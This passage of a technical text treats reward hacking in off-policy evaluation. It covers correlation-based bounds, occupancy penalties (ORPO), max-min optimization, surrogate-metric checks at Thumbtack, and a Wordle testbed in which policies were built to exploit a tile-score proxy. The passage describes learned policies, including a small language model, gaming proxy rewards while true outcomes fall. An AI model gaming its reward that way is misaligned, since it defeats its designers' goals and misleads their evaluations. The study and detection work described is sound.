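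The remedy is to keep some records untouched until the choice is final. The shop could choose a headline using half of its 10,000 records and estimate its purchase rate from the other half, where the winner's expected rate is again 5%. The estimate is less certain because it uses fewer records, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points instead of the 1.0 for a headline chosen in advance and estimated from all of them. The manager must also accept the result, because if she rejects it and tries the runner-up on the same records, they become part of the selection.

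A learning algorithm may compare far more than 20 policies during training. Guha and Pathak trained a new payment policy to maximize the profit predicted by their off-policy estimators. In a simulated comparison based on past test data, it achieved higher returns than an existing policy at about the same cost. But training favored payments with high predicted profit, including any for which the prediction was too high. Because nobody had run the new policy, the comparison couldn't show how much of the gain was real.

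## How far can a policy move before the proxy's past record stops counting?

A company may have years of evidence that a proxy rises and falls with the outcome, but no outcome data for its new policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the past correlation to limit how far the outcome can fall when a new policy raises the proxy.

They compare everything with a base policy, such as the logging policy or ordinary human driving. They take pairs of state and action in the proportions in which the base policy visits them, and calculate the correlation *r* between the proxy reward and the true reward of those pairs. If *r* is positive, the proxy is r-correlated with respect to that base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true value than the base policy:

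V_Y(π) < V_Y(π₀).

The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it does this.

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Training on that reward would lower the outcome, but it wouldn't be reward hacking. The base policy's outcome is the threshold, so a policy with mediocre results isn't hacking if it beats the base policy. Only rescaled copies of the true reward met an earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy.

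In this definition, rewards depend on the state and the action. In the shop, the rewards are each notification's average clicks and average purchases, which have a correlation of −0.69. Clicks are therefore not an r-correlated proxy for purchases, even though clicking and buying have a correlation of 0.58 among customers.

### Two lower bounds

Let ω(s, a) again be the occupancy ratio, here of the new policy to the base policy. Values in this section are per-step averages. We standardize the proxy and outcome rewards by subtracting their averages under the base policy and dividing by their standard deviations under that policy, and call the results z_M and z_Y. Their averages under the new policy, G_M and G_Y, are the gains in the proxy and the outcome, in standard deviations.

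Laidlaw and colleagues in effect split the proxy into a part that follows the outcome and a remainder:

z_M = r z_Y + u.

Under the base policy, *u* averages zero, is uncorrelated with z_Y and has variance 1 − r². Under the new policy, G_M equals r G_Y plus the new average of *u*. That average is the danger, because it raises the proxy without helping the outcome. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits it:

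E₀[ωu] = E₀[(ω − 1)u] ≤ √( E₀[(ω − 1)²] · E₀[u²] ) = √( χ² (1 − r²) ),

where E₀ is an average under the base policy. The variance of the ratios, E₀[(ω − 1)²], is again a chi-squared divergence, this time between the two occupancy measures. Rearranging gives the bound:

G_Y ≥ (1/r) ( G_M − √((1 − r²)χ²) ).

We can also split the outcome instead of the proxy:

z_Y = r z_M + v.

The gain in the outcome is then r G_M plus the new average of *v*. Since *v* is uncorrelated with the proxy, it can respond only to the part of ω − 1 that is also uncorrelated with the proxy. The other part has variance G_M², because E₀[(ω − 1)z_M] = G_M, so a variance of χ² − G_M² remains. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to that part gives

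G_Y ≥ r G_M − √( (1 − r²)(χ² − G_M²) ).

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive the same bound differently in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They consider every reward function that has correlation *r* with the proxy, find the one under which a policy does worst, and train the policy to maximize this worst-case reward. They call this method max-min. For any policy that keeps to visited pairs, some reward function in the set attains the bound exactly, so no tighter bound can be derived from *r*, G_M and χ² alone.

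The two bounds reach zero at the same divergence. The first does so when G_M² = (1 − r²)χ². In the second, zero requires r²G_M² = (1 − r²)(χ² − G_M²), and moving the G_M² terms to one side gives the same equation. For a positive proxy gain, both therefore guarantee an improvement only while

χ² < G_M² / (1 − r²).

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. The limit is 1/0.36, or 2.78. For single decisions, this corresponds to an effective sample of 1/(1 + 2.78), or about 26% of the records.

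| Divergence | Effective sample, single decisions | First bound on the outcome | Max-min bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 26% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| 7.11 | 12% | −0.75 | −0.68 |

The table starts at 1 because G_M can't exceed √χ². Raising the proxy by one standard deviation therefore cuts the effective sample by at least half. At exactly 1, the policy changes how often it visits each pair only in proportion to that pair's proxy reward, so the remainder *v* has no effect and the outcome rises by exactly 0.8.

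The largest guarantee the first bound can give is smaller for weaker proxies, even though the bound divides by *r*. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the bound can never exceed √χ² multiplied by (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. With a divergence of 1, this maximum is 0.5 standard deviations for r = 0.8, but only 0.05 for r = 0.1.

### Crossing the limit

Beyond the limit, the known correlation no longer rules out a loss, but the outcome may still improve. For every *r* between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct examples in which a policy could raise both the proxy and the outcome but the bound can never be positive. Their example for *r* = 0.5 has three cases that are equally common under the base policy. The proxy and outcome are 1 and 1 in the first case, 0 and −1 in the second, and −1 and 0 in the third. A policy can choose between the first two cases but can't change how often the third occurs.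 Always choosing the first case over the second raises the outcome by 0.82 standard deviations, yet the first bound is −0.60. A learner that maximized the bound would leave the base policy unchanged. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct examples for every *r* in which maximizing the bound finds the best policy for the outcome.

Taking a smaller step in the same direction doesn't restore the guarantee. Suppose the company runs the new policy in a random half of episodes and the base policy in the rest. The proxy gain halves, and the divergence and its limit both fall to a quarter of what they were, so a policy that was over the limit stays over it. The smaller step is still safer because the largest possible loss also halves.

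For single decisions, the divergence in these bounds is the variance of the importance weights, so moving far from the old policy both makes estimates noisy and loses the guarantee. More records reduce the noise but don't restore the guarantee. With 10,000 records and a divergence of 2.78, the effective sample is still about 2,650. If the log contains the outcome, we can often estimate the new policy's value well beyond the limit, as we did for the shop's purchases at a divergence of 7.11. The bounds are most useful when only a few records include the outcome.

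### Small steps in the shop

The max-min bound also holds when *r* is negative, so we can apply it to the shop's notifications. The target policy raises average clicks by 2.48 standard deviations across notifications. With *r* = −0.69 and a divergence of 7.11, the bound is a loss of 2.42 standard deviations, or 0.0265 purchases, which equals the true loss. With only three notifications, purchases can depart from the pattern of clicks in just two ways, one giving this loss and the other a loss of 0.011 purchases.

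An analyst might instead use the customer-level correlation of 0.58, treating each customer's response as part of the record. The bounds would still be valid, but no policy the shop could run would qualify for a guarantee. A guarantee requires G_M² to exceed 0.66χ², and G_M² is at most 0.03χ² because the choice of notification accounts for only 3% of the variance in clicks.

A much smaller change of policy can also do harm when the correlation between actions is negative. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies training a policy to imitate only the recorded episodes that succeeded. If the shop imitated the notifications that led to purchases, it would send A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, and purchases would rise from 0.050 to 0.0524. If it counted clicks as successes, the probabilities would be 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, and purchases would fall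 to 0.0467. This second policy has a divergence of only 0.19 and keeps 84% of the effective sample.

Russo gives an exact formula for such cases. Within a given situation, the improvement from imitating proxy successes equals the improvement from imitating true successes multiplied by two factors. The first is the ratio of the two success rates' variation across actions, each measured relative to its average. The second is the correlation between the two rates across actions. In the shop these factors are 2.01 and −0.69, so imitating proxy successes loses 0.0033 purchases, whereas imitating true successes gains 0.0024.

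The same proxy can help or harm depending on where engineers set the threshold for success. In Russo's example, one option out of 100 reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 but often give close to 0 or 1. Raising the threshold to a fairly high reward at first makes the reliable option stand out more, but if the threshold is too high, the policy selects volatile options that occasionally give almost 1, and its average reward falls.

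### Measuring the correlation

Estimating the correlation *r* requires outcomes as well as proxy values, so someone has to record the outcome for at least a sample of the base policy's decisions. Suppose 100 such records give a correlation of 0.8. If both rewards are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval for *r* runs from 0.72 to 0.86. For a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the limit on the divergence could then be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.9.

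Laidlaw and colleagues show that when a model learns the proxy from outcome data, *r* is at least 1 − ε if the model's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the outcome's variance under the base policy. An error of 20% of the variance therefore ensures a correlation of at least 0.8, but calculating the error also requires outcome data. The result holds only for the base policy that produced the test data, so a company that adopts the new policy and then wants to improve on it must measure *r* again.

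Even a perfect correlation doesn't cover actions that the base policy never takes. Suppose the shop's old policy had sent only A and B. B has more clicks and more purchases, and two points always lie on a line, so *r* would be 1. An analyst who calculated the divergence from those records alone would find no penalty and expect purchases to rise with clicks. But the target policy mostly sends C, which isn't in those records. Both bounds require overlap. Without it, the true divergence is infinite, and the worst reward for an unvisited pair in the max-min problem can be arbitrarily low.

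### Why similar actions can lead to different states

Engineers often keep a new policy close to the old one by penalizing differences between the two policies' action probabilities in each state. This is easier than comparing occupancy measures because engineers can calculate action probabilities directly. But over many steps, small differences in these probabilities can add up to large differences in the states the two policies reach.

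In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy can move from a good state to a bad one at any step but can never return. The proxy wrongly gives the bad state the higher reward. With γ = 0.99, the base policy leaves the good state with probability 1% per step and spends about half its discounted time in each state. A policy that leaves with probability 2% has almost the same action probabilities, but it spends only a third of its discounted time in the good state. With γ = 0.999 and leaving probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the two policies' action probabilities are even closer, but the good state's share still falls from a half to a third.

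They use this construction to prove that for any penalty from a broad family of distances between action probabilities, however engineers scale it, there is a case where a policy improves the penalized proxy but produces a worse outcome than the base policy.

### Experiments in five environments

The first bound suggests training the policy to maximize the proxy's value minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_M √(1 − r²) and σ_M is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. The penalty weakens as the correlation r gets stronger.

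Laidlaw and colleagues call their training method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). They collect episodes from the base policy and the current policy, and train a neural network to tell which policy produced each state and action. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the occupancy ratio. They subtract a penalty based on this ratio from the proxy reward, update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeat.

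They tested the method in traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators that Pan and colleagues had used earlier, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the glucose simulator, a policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, and the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin. In the fifth environment, they trained a language model using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one in place of the true reward. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training without a penalty led to reward hacking.

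The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, so for negative figures the best are closest to zero.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Grid world | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Action penalty, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
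| Occupancy penalty, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as action |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Occupancy penalty, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | same as action |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tested |

The action and occupancy penalties differed most clearly in the glucose results. The action penalty prevented the disaster but did slightly worse than the base policy, because giving a little less insulin at each step still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. It achieved only 11% in the pandemic simulator, and in traffic the action penalty did nearly as well as the occupancy penalty. For language models, the two penalties are equivalent under the usual setup, in which a whole answer counts as one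 action.

These are each method's best results, and the researchers picked the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward. The results depended heavily on that strength. In the glucose simulator, the occupancy penalty's result fell to −164.0 with the weakest setting and to −113.3 with the strongest, both worse than the base policy.

The figure for the strongest setting is surprising, because λ then equals σ_M, which should be enough for any positive *r*. The theorem assumes exact occupancy ratios, and its guarantee covers only a policy that does at least as well as the base policy on the penalized objective. Real training may meet neither condition. To keep training stable, the researchers also dropped the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating the divergence, but large ratios affect the bound most.

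### Chi-squared and KL penalties

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual penalty in language-model training, grows with the logarithm of the occupancy ratio, whereas the chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself. If a new policy visits a state 1,000 times as often as the base policy did, the logarithm of the ratio is only 6.9. A KL penalty therefore discourages behaviour that was very rare under the base policy much less than a chi-squared penalty does.

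Russo works out how much probability a new policy can give to a rare action under a fixed limit on its divergence from the old policy. The table applies this to a limit of 1 in each divergence measure.

| Old probability of the action | Highest new probability, chi-squared | Highest new probability, KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 16% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The two budgets aren't directly comparable, but when the action becomes 100 times rarer, the chi-squared limit falls tenfold, while the KL limit falls by less than half.

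Very rare actions can be very harmful without much affecting the statistics of the old records. Suppose an action occurs once in a million decisions under the base policy and has an outcome 500 standard deviations below average. It accounts for only a quarter of the outcome's variance under that policy. Taking it 0.1% of the time lowers the average outcome by half a standard deviation, and taking it 9.5% of the time lowers it by about 47. No fixed KL budget, however small, can rule out such losses, because the action could be even rarer and its outcome correspondingly worse.

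Neither the KL nor the chi-squared penalty stops a policy from dropping actions it used to take. Suppose a base policy takes two actions 49% of the time each and a third 2% of the time. A policy that always takes the first action has a chi-squared divergence of 1.04 from the base policy, and one that always takes the third has a divergence of 49. The KL divergences are 0.71 and 3.9.

In the experiments, chi-squared's advantage over KL was mostly modest. With occupancy penalties on states and actions, it was large only in the grid world. With penalties on states alone, KL did better in the pandemic simulator, scoring −10.24 against −10.68. But chi-squared worked over a wider range of settings, which helps when nobody can tune the penalty against the true outcome.

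### The max-min method in practice

Liu and colleagues criticize ORPO for using the true reward to choose the penalty's strength, since a real designer wouldn't have that reward. They also found that ORPO's network for estimating occupancy ratios was undertrained. The network underestimated large ratios, so some policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never visited.

To test the second criticism separately, they retrained ORPO with the same objective but a better-trained network. Its worst-case results improved, and it spent significantly less time on unvisited pairs. So part of the problem was in measuring the distance, and a different bound wouldn't have fixed that part.

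They then compared both versions with their max-min method in the same five environments. Max-min had the best worst-case results, as we would expect since it optimizes for the worst case, and remained competitive on the true reward. They excluded episodes that reached unvisited pairs from these results and reported separately how often policies reached such pairs. They found none in the pandemic and glucose simulators, but acknowledge that the network may have missed rare events.

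In a more independent test, they fixed the trained policies and drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, max-min had a higher average reward and less variation than ORPO across a wide range of correlations. The differences in average shrank as the correlation fell.

The method still needs a value for *r*. Liu and colleagues tried several and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose because the resulting policies had the best worst-case results. These settings don't measure how well the proxies follow the true rewards. Assuming a higher *r* improves the calculated worst case for any policy that raises the proxy, so the result means little without evidence that *r* is right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that *r* can only be estimated approximately and that there is no principled way to choose it yet.

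Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is made up of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This excludes implausible worst cases and shows which features the policy is most vulnerable to. This version did best when the worst-case reward used the features it had trained on, but it did worse when the evaluation added features missing from the proxy, such as the political cost of a lockdown.

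## Can the records show that a policy is exploiting its proxy?

When the records contain both the proxy and the outcome, an analyst can estimate how a new policy would change each. The new policy exploits its proxy if it raises the proxy but lowers the outcome, compared with the old policy. "Exploits" here describes results and doesn't imply intent.

### Estimating both changes from the same records

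The analyst starts with records that nobody used to train or choose the policy, and gives each one its importance weight *w*. She averages (w − 1)M to estimate the change in the proxy and (w − 1)Y to estimate the change in the outcome. She reports both estimates with their intervals, the effective sample size and the average weight, which should be close to 1. There are four possible verdicts:

- Improvement: the outcome's interval lies above zero.
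- Exploitation: the proxy's interval lies above zero and the outcome's lies below it.
- General decline: both intervals lie below zero.
- Undetermined: all other results, and any log in which the average weight is far from 1 or a few records carry most of the weight.

A policy can improve the outcome even if the proxy falls. If the shop stopped sending C and sent A two-thirds of the time and B one-third of the time, clicks would fall by 0.018 and purchases would rise by 0.003. The shop should adopt that policy and look for a better proxy.

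The table applies the test to typical logs from the shop's original policy.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Records | Effective sample | Change in clicks | Change in purchases | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.75, 0.05 (modest policy) | 10,000 | 5,085 | 0.0125 ± 0.0072 | 0.0060 ± 0.0046 | Improvement |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 (target policy) | 10,000 | 1,233 | 0.1475 ± 0.0276 | −0.0265 ± 0.0080 | Exploitation |
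| 0.87, 0, 0.13 | 10,000 | 6,991 | −0.0090 ± 0.0048 | −0.0039 ± 0.0031 | General decline |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 (target policy) | 500 | 62 | 0.1475 ± 0.1233 | −0.0265 ± 0.0356 | Undetermined |

The click and purchase estimates need the same weights. If the analyst uses full weights for clicks but caps the weights for purchases at 2, she would estimate that the modest policy raises clicks by 0.0125 and lowers purchases by 0.003, and would wrongly conclude that a good policy is exploiting its proxy. If she caps both, the same policy would appear to lower both clicks and purchases. Full weights avoid both mistakes, although with a small log the estimates may be too imprecise to support a conclusion.

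If the intervals are accurate, a policy that leaves the outcome unchanged has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrongly judged to exploit its proxy. An analyst who tests 40 such policies should therefore expect up to one wrong verdict on average.

She can also test directly whether purchases keep pace with clicks. If older records give 0.37 purchases per click, she averages (w − 1)(Y − 0.37M), which estimates the change in purchases minus the change predicted from clicks. With only 500 records, the estimate for the target policy is −0.081 ± 0.049. That is too few records to show that sales fall, but enough to show that the old conversion rate won't hold under the new policy.

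### When the outcome is missing or late

If the log contains only clicks, the analyst might predict purchases from them at 0.37 per click. The predicted change in purchases then always has the same sign as the change in clicks, so the test can never return a verdict of exploitation. Whether the prediction is right depends on surrogacy. The error in the predicted value is

E_π[ Y − μ(M, X) ],

the average difference between the true outcome and the surrogate index when the new policy makes the decisions.

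*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes measuring this error by collecting 50 to 200 true outcomes under each new policy and testing whether the average error is zero. The shop could send C to 100 customers and wait to see what they buy. About 30 would click, so the index would predict 11 purchases, but there would be only about two. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a large gap. An average error of zero is a weaker condition than surrogacy because overestimates for some customers can cancel underestimates for others.

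The few outcomes that are available may not represent the rest. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, distinguishes three situations. An outcome may be missing because not enough time has passed or nobody paid to measure it. It may be missing for reasons connected with what the customer did after the treatment. Or it may not exist for some customers, as with the order value of someone who bought nothing. Comparing only buyers would then be misleading, because the treatment affects who buys. Chen recommends using an outcome that every customer has, such as revenue, with zero recorded for those who bought nothing.

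Even when outcomes are missing at random, a test can fail to detect a serious problem. Chen simulated experiments with 10,000 customers and outcomes for 20% of them. When a fifth of the treatment's effect bypassed the proxy, 95% intervals from the surrogate index contained the true effect only 68% of the time. A test comparing the index with an estimate corrected using the available outcomes detected the problem in 13.6% of runs.

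Larger experiments still had this blind spot, but for smaller violations. With 10,000 customers, the test missed most violations in which 9% to 37% of the effect bypassed the proxy, even though violations of that size made the intervals unreliable. With 100,000 customers, the range was 3% to 16%. A larger sample makes small violations easier to detect, but it also narrows the index's interval, so a smaller bias is enough to make it exclude the true value. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that the proxy is sound.

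Chen prefers to use the available outcomes to correct the prediction:

effect among customers with outcomes + λ (predicted effect among all customers − predicted effect among customers with outcomes).

If outcomes are missing at random, the correction, with λ chosen to minimize the variance, works even when the index is poor. In a simulated experiment that needed six weeks to observe every outcome, the corrected estimate saved about half a week, while a valid surrogate index would have saved three and a half. When the treatment's effect changed while customers were still joining, the corrected estimate's intervals contained the true value only 57% of the time.

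### Five checks at Thumbtack

Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, study late outcomes at Thumbtack, an online marketplace. The company uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses a push notification for each user and learns from the response to the one it sent. The outcome takes up to 30 days, so the algorithm learns from a faster proxy. Lee and colleagues propose five checks, in this order:

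1. Does the proxy point the right way? It should correlate with the outcome among users, and messages with a higher average proxy should also have a higher average outcome.
2. Does the company need a personalized policy? It should first compare one with a single best message and with an algorithm that ignores differences between users.
3. Can the algorithm learn from the proxy quickly enough? Engineers can find out by replaying a randomized log step by step and keeping the records in which the algorithm's choice matches the recorded one.
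4. Are the intervals honest? If the log spreads its choices evenly over *K* messages, a policy that always picks one message per user matches only about one record in *K*.
5. How long must the company wait before the algorithm has learned and the outcomes have arrived?

A proxy that passes is ready for a live test. Lee and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, because a single log with only a few messages can't justify them.

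A simulation to test the first check used five messages with outcome rates spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.30. The proxy was the outcome plus noise and a bonus for each message, with the largest bonus for the worst message. The rank correlation between proxy and outcome was +0.77 among users but −1.0 across messages. A policy trained on the proxy chose the worst message, whose outcome rate of 0.10 was 50% below the 0.20 from random choice and 67% below the best message's 0.30. When the bonuses instead favoured the better messages, the correlation among users was almost the same, at +0.80, but the trained policy chose the best message.

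This is the surrogate paradox again. The same check would stop the shop, because average clicks and average purchases have a rank correlation of −0.5 across its three notifications.

The evidence from real data is more mixed. Lee and colleagues used public records of forest plots, where a policy predicts which of seven types of tree cover a plot has. The outcome is whether the prediction is correct, and the proxy is a classifier's confidence in it. They then trained the classifier with more emphasis on rare types, a common adjustment whose strength is set by γ. Without the adjustment, choosing the type with the highest confidence was 50% more accurate than always choosing the most common type. It was 27% less accurate at γ = 2 and 83% less accurate at γ = 4.

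The correlation across actions can miss this failure, although Lee and colleagues conclude that only this correlation catches it. At γ = 2, the policy was already harmful, but the correlation was +0.21 across actions and +0.32 among individual plots, so the check would have let the policy through. The correlation across actions did turn negative first, reaching −0.14 at γ = 3 while the correlation among plots was still +0.05. But it compares averages for whole types of cover, while the policy chooses separately for each plot. Estimating the policy's accuracy directly from randomized records is a better test.

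Three other simulations covered the rest of the protocol. In the first, two proxies favoured the same messages, but one was available for every event and the other for one event in ten. Policies trained on the whole log did equally well with either, but in a replay, the algorithm with the more frequent proxy was 50 percentage points ahead early on. In the second simulation, users didn't differ in which message suited them, yet a personalized policy beat random choice by 11.6%, entirely by avoiding poor messages. Anyone who compares a policy only with random choice could mistake such a gain for a benefit of personalization. In the third, a 14-day delay in the proxy kept the algorithm from converging within 60 days.

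### Narrow intervals around wrong answers

The fourth check matters for the joint test because a biased estimate with a narrow interval can make a wrong result look certain. On the forest data, the direct method gave a 95% interval of 0.679 to 0.688 for a policy whose true accuracy was 0.729. The intervals from weighting and from the doubly robust estimator were about six times as wide and contained the true value.

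Lee and colleagues found the same problem in about 10,000 records from the fashion retailer's Open Bandit data. The true click rate of the policy under evaluation was 0.00420, but the direct method's interval ran from 0.00438 to 0.00474. Weighting gave intervals that contained the true rate but were about 0.008 wide, nearly twice the rate. Most policies evaluated on such a log should be reported as "undetermined". The direct method's error came from a poor model of the outcome, and in a separate simulation it did not shrink as the log grew from 500 to 50,000 records.

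Analysts can also make an interval too narrow by misusing the bootstrap. If they average 1,000 resampled estimates and use the standard error of that average, the interval is about 32 times too narrow. Taking the middle 95% of the resampled estimates avoids this error.

### What happened when Thumbtack ran the checks

Thumbtack's own log came from a randomized test of about five messages. The proxy in use, a same-day signal, correlated with conversion among users, but its rank correlation with conversion across messages was about −0.8. That correlation became positive when the engineers measured the proxy over a longer period.

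This is a reason to distrust the same-day proxy, but it doesn't prove that the proxy does harm. With only five messages, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of −0.8 or lower about one time in 15, even if the averages contained no error. Lee and colleagues report a wide interval for the correlation and call the deployment an anecdote. With correct intervals, no candidate proxy led to a detectably better policy than the one already running.

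Lee and colleagues then deployed the proxy that had done best in their checks, in a new test with five messages. The company's main result did not change overall. In an exploratory analysis of one group of users, for whom the messages differed in effect, the trained policy beat random assignment by 43% (z = 3.11). Lee and colleagues attribute the lack of overall change to the messages being too similar for any policy to gain from choosing between them. That is plausible, but if so, the test could hardly have shown whether their checks had led them to a better proxy. Randomizing users between the old and new proxies would have been the decisive comparison, but they did not do this.

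### Known exploitation in a word game

Thumbtack never had a policy known to exploit its proxy. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, which a single author posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, describes an attempt to build such policies and look for them in another policy's records. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word. Green tiles mark letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere. The author used a small language model and only 156 possible words, and so knew the exact probability of every guess.

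The proxy was the average tile score per guess, with yellow tiles worth more than green ones. The outcome was a graded score that rewarded solving the game in fewer guesses. Before training, the proxy looked reasonable. An ordinary policy scored 1.72 times as much on it as random guessing did, and the proxy's correlation with the graded score was +0.67.

The author first tried to produce exploitation with reinforcement learning and failed seven times. In the early attempts, collecting yellow tiles was worth too little compared with playing well, and some runs produced better players. Using the total tile score instead of the average made longer games more rewarding. In the sixth run, the model began to prolong its games partway through training but had stopped by the end. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not produce exploitation either.

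So the author wrote a script that collected yellow tiles and avoided likely solutions, then trained the model to imitate it to different degrees. This is an important limitation because these exploiting policies may be easier to notice than ones that develop through training. The sixth policy, which was trained with reinforcement learning on the flawed proxy, stayed fairly close to the logging policy, but imitating a script can move a policy much further away.

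The logging policy played 2,000 games, making a random guess 15% of the time. The table gives each policy's effective sample as a share of those games. "Rare guesses" are those the logging policy would make almost only when guessing at random.

| Policy | Graded performance | Effective sample | Estimated proxy | True proxy | Rare guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | About the same | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.401 | 5% |
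| Sixth training run | Slightly lower | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 | 2% |
| Degraded policy | Lower | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 | 12% |
| Benign improver | Higher | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 1% |
| Retracted case | About the same | 0.00 | 0.504 | 0.563 | 12% |
| Mild exploitation | Lower | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 | 16% |
| Exploitation with more games solved | Lower | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 | 15% |
| Severe exploitation | Lower | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 15% |

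The three exploiting policies all had effective samples of fewer than ten games, which round to zero. But the benign improver, which played much better than the logging policy, also fell below the author's threshold of 0.05, while the degraded policy, which had become worse on both measures, stayed above it. An alarm based on this threshold would therefore have stopped the best player along with the exploiting policies, and let the degraded policy through.

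Above the threshold, the estimates of the proxy were close to the true values. Below it, two happened to be exactly right and one was too low by 0.12. An analyst could not have told which of those three was wrong without running the policies.

### Looking for a sign specific to exploitation

The exploiting policies might have stood out only because they were far from the logging policy. To check this, the author adjusted the randomness of the harmless policy until the variance of its weights was similar to that of the exploiting policy that solved more games. The adjusted policy was still harmless and played better than the logging policy.

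The author then compared six diagnostics across 20 subsets of the log: the effective sample size, the entropy of the weights, the share of weight in the top 1% of games, the largest weight, the variance of the weights and the weighted estimate of the proxy. Four were more abnormal for the exploiting policy. But to count as specific to exploitation, a diagnostic also had to correlate more strongly with the estimated gap between proxy and outcome than with the variance of the weights, by a margin of 0.15.

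None of the six diagnostics passed. Effective sample size came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.44 with the estimated gap, below the required 0.50. This is weak evidence of a relationship, because with 20 independent subsets the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.74. The estimated gap also used the same unreliable weights as the diagnostics, which alone could make them correlate.

The share of rare guesses looked more promising. It was at most 5% for the policies the author classed as benign and at least 12% for the degraded and exploiting ones. The author calls this a candidate pattern and says that a benign policy with unusual preferences could be an exception. The retracted case is arguably one already, since 12% of its guesses were rare but its graded performance hardly changed.

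That case also shows that direct tests can mislead. The policy first appeared to lower graded performance by 0.051, and the author certified it as exploiting its proxy. In two repetitions, all policies played the same secret words and the changes were −0.002 and +0.002, so the author withdrew the certification.

Some of the same caution applies to the exploiting policy that solved more games. Compared with the model before this training, it raised the share of games solved from 0.530 to 0.645 but took longer over them. The proxy rose from 0.390 to 0.527, while graded performance fell from 0.245 to 0.207. The joint test would show an improvement if the outcome were games solved, but exploitation if it were the graded score. However, the fall of 0.038 is smaller than the fall that disappeared on repetition. The later comparison was less noisy because it used the same 200 words for both policies,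 but the post gives no interval for the fall. The policy did worse on 35% of the games and better on 36%.

All the effective sample sizes and weighted estimates come from one random seed, one small model and one flawed proxy. One example is enough to make the study good evidence that a low effective sample size can accompany a real improvement, but it is weak evidence about how exploitation usually looks in a log.

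### What an alarm means

The effective sample depends only on the two policies' probabilities. Suppose C led to 0.20 purchases per notification instead of 0.02. The target policy would lead to about 2.7 times as many purchases as the old one, but the weights in the log and the effective sample of 12.3% would not change. No diagnostic calculated from the weights alone can distinguish the two cases. A pattern in the weights might be useful if exploiting policies tend to choose rarer actions than good ones, but someone would have to show that for the system in question.

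Landesberg and Narayan's results with language models show how an alarm based on weights differs from one based on outcomes. The effective sample was below 1% for all three of these systems, at 0.6% for one with a changed prompt, 0.7% for a larger model and 0.4% for a deliberately unhelpful system. Their test of the average prediction error flagged only the unhelpful system, whose scores were 0.31 lower than predicted on a scale from 0 to 1.

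But a policy can trigger an alarm about prediction errors without lowering the outcome. If the shop sent B 80% of the time and C 20%, clicks would rise by 0.045, and the old conversion rate would predict 0.017 more purchases. The true gain would be 0.002, so the prediction would be too high, but the policy would still be slightly better than the old one.

A low effective sample size therefore means the shop can't settle the question from the log, and a prediction error means the proxy's past relation to the outcome has changed. The shop needs an estimate of the outcome itself before it can conclude that a policy exploits its proxy, so the sensible response to either alarm is to collect outcomes under the new policy, on a small scale if the possible harm is serious.

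### Randomizing a small share of actions

A company can prepare for such checks before it has a new policy. If it chooses a share ε of its actions at random from *K* options, each option has a probability of at least ε/K, and no single decision can have a weight above K/ε. In a later test, Thumbtack randomized 10% of its choices among five messages, so each message had a probability of at least 2%.

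If the shop never sends C, and sends A two times in three and B one time in three, it can't use its log to tell what the target policy would do. Choosing notifications at random would lead to an average of 0.0433 purchases per customer, compared with 0.0533 under the shop's current policy, so the shop would lose an average of 0.01 purchases for each customer it randomized. The table shows how many purchases it would lose over 10,000 customers and how precisely it could then estimate the true change in purchases, −0.030.

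| Share randomized | Customers who receive C | Purchases lost | Effective sample | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none for C | no valid estimate |
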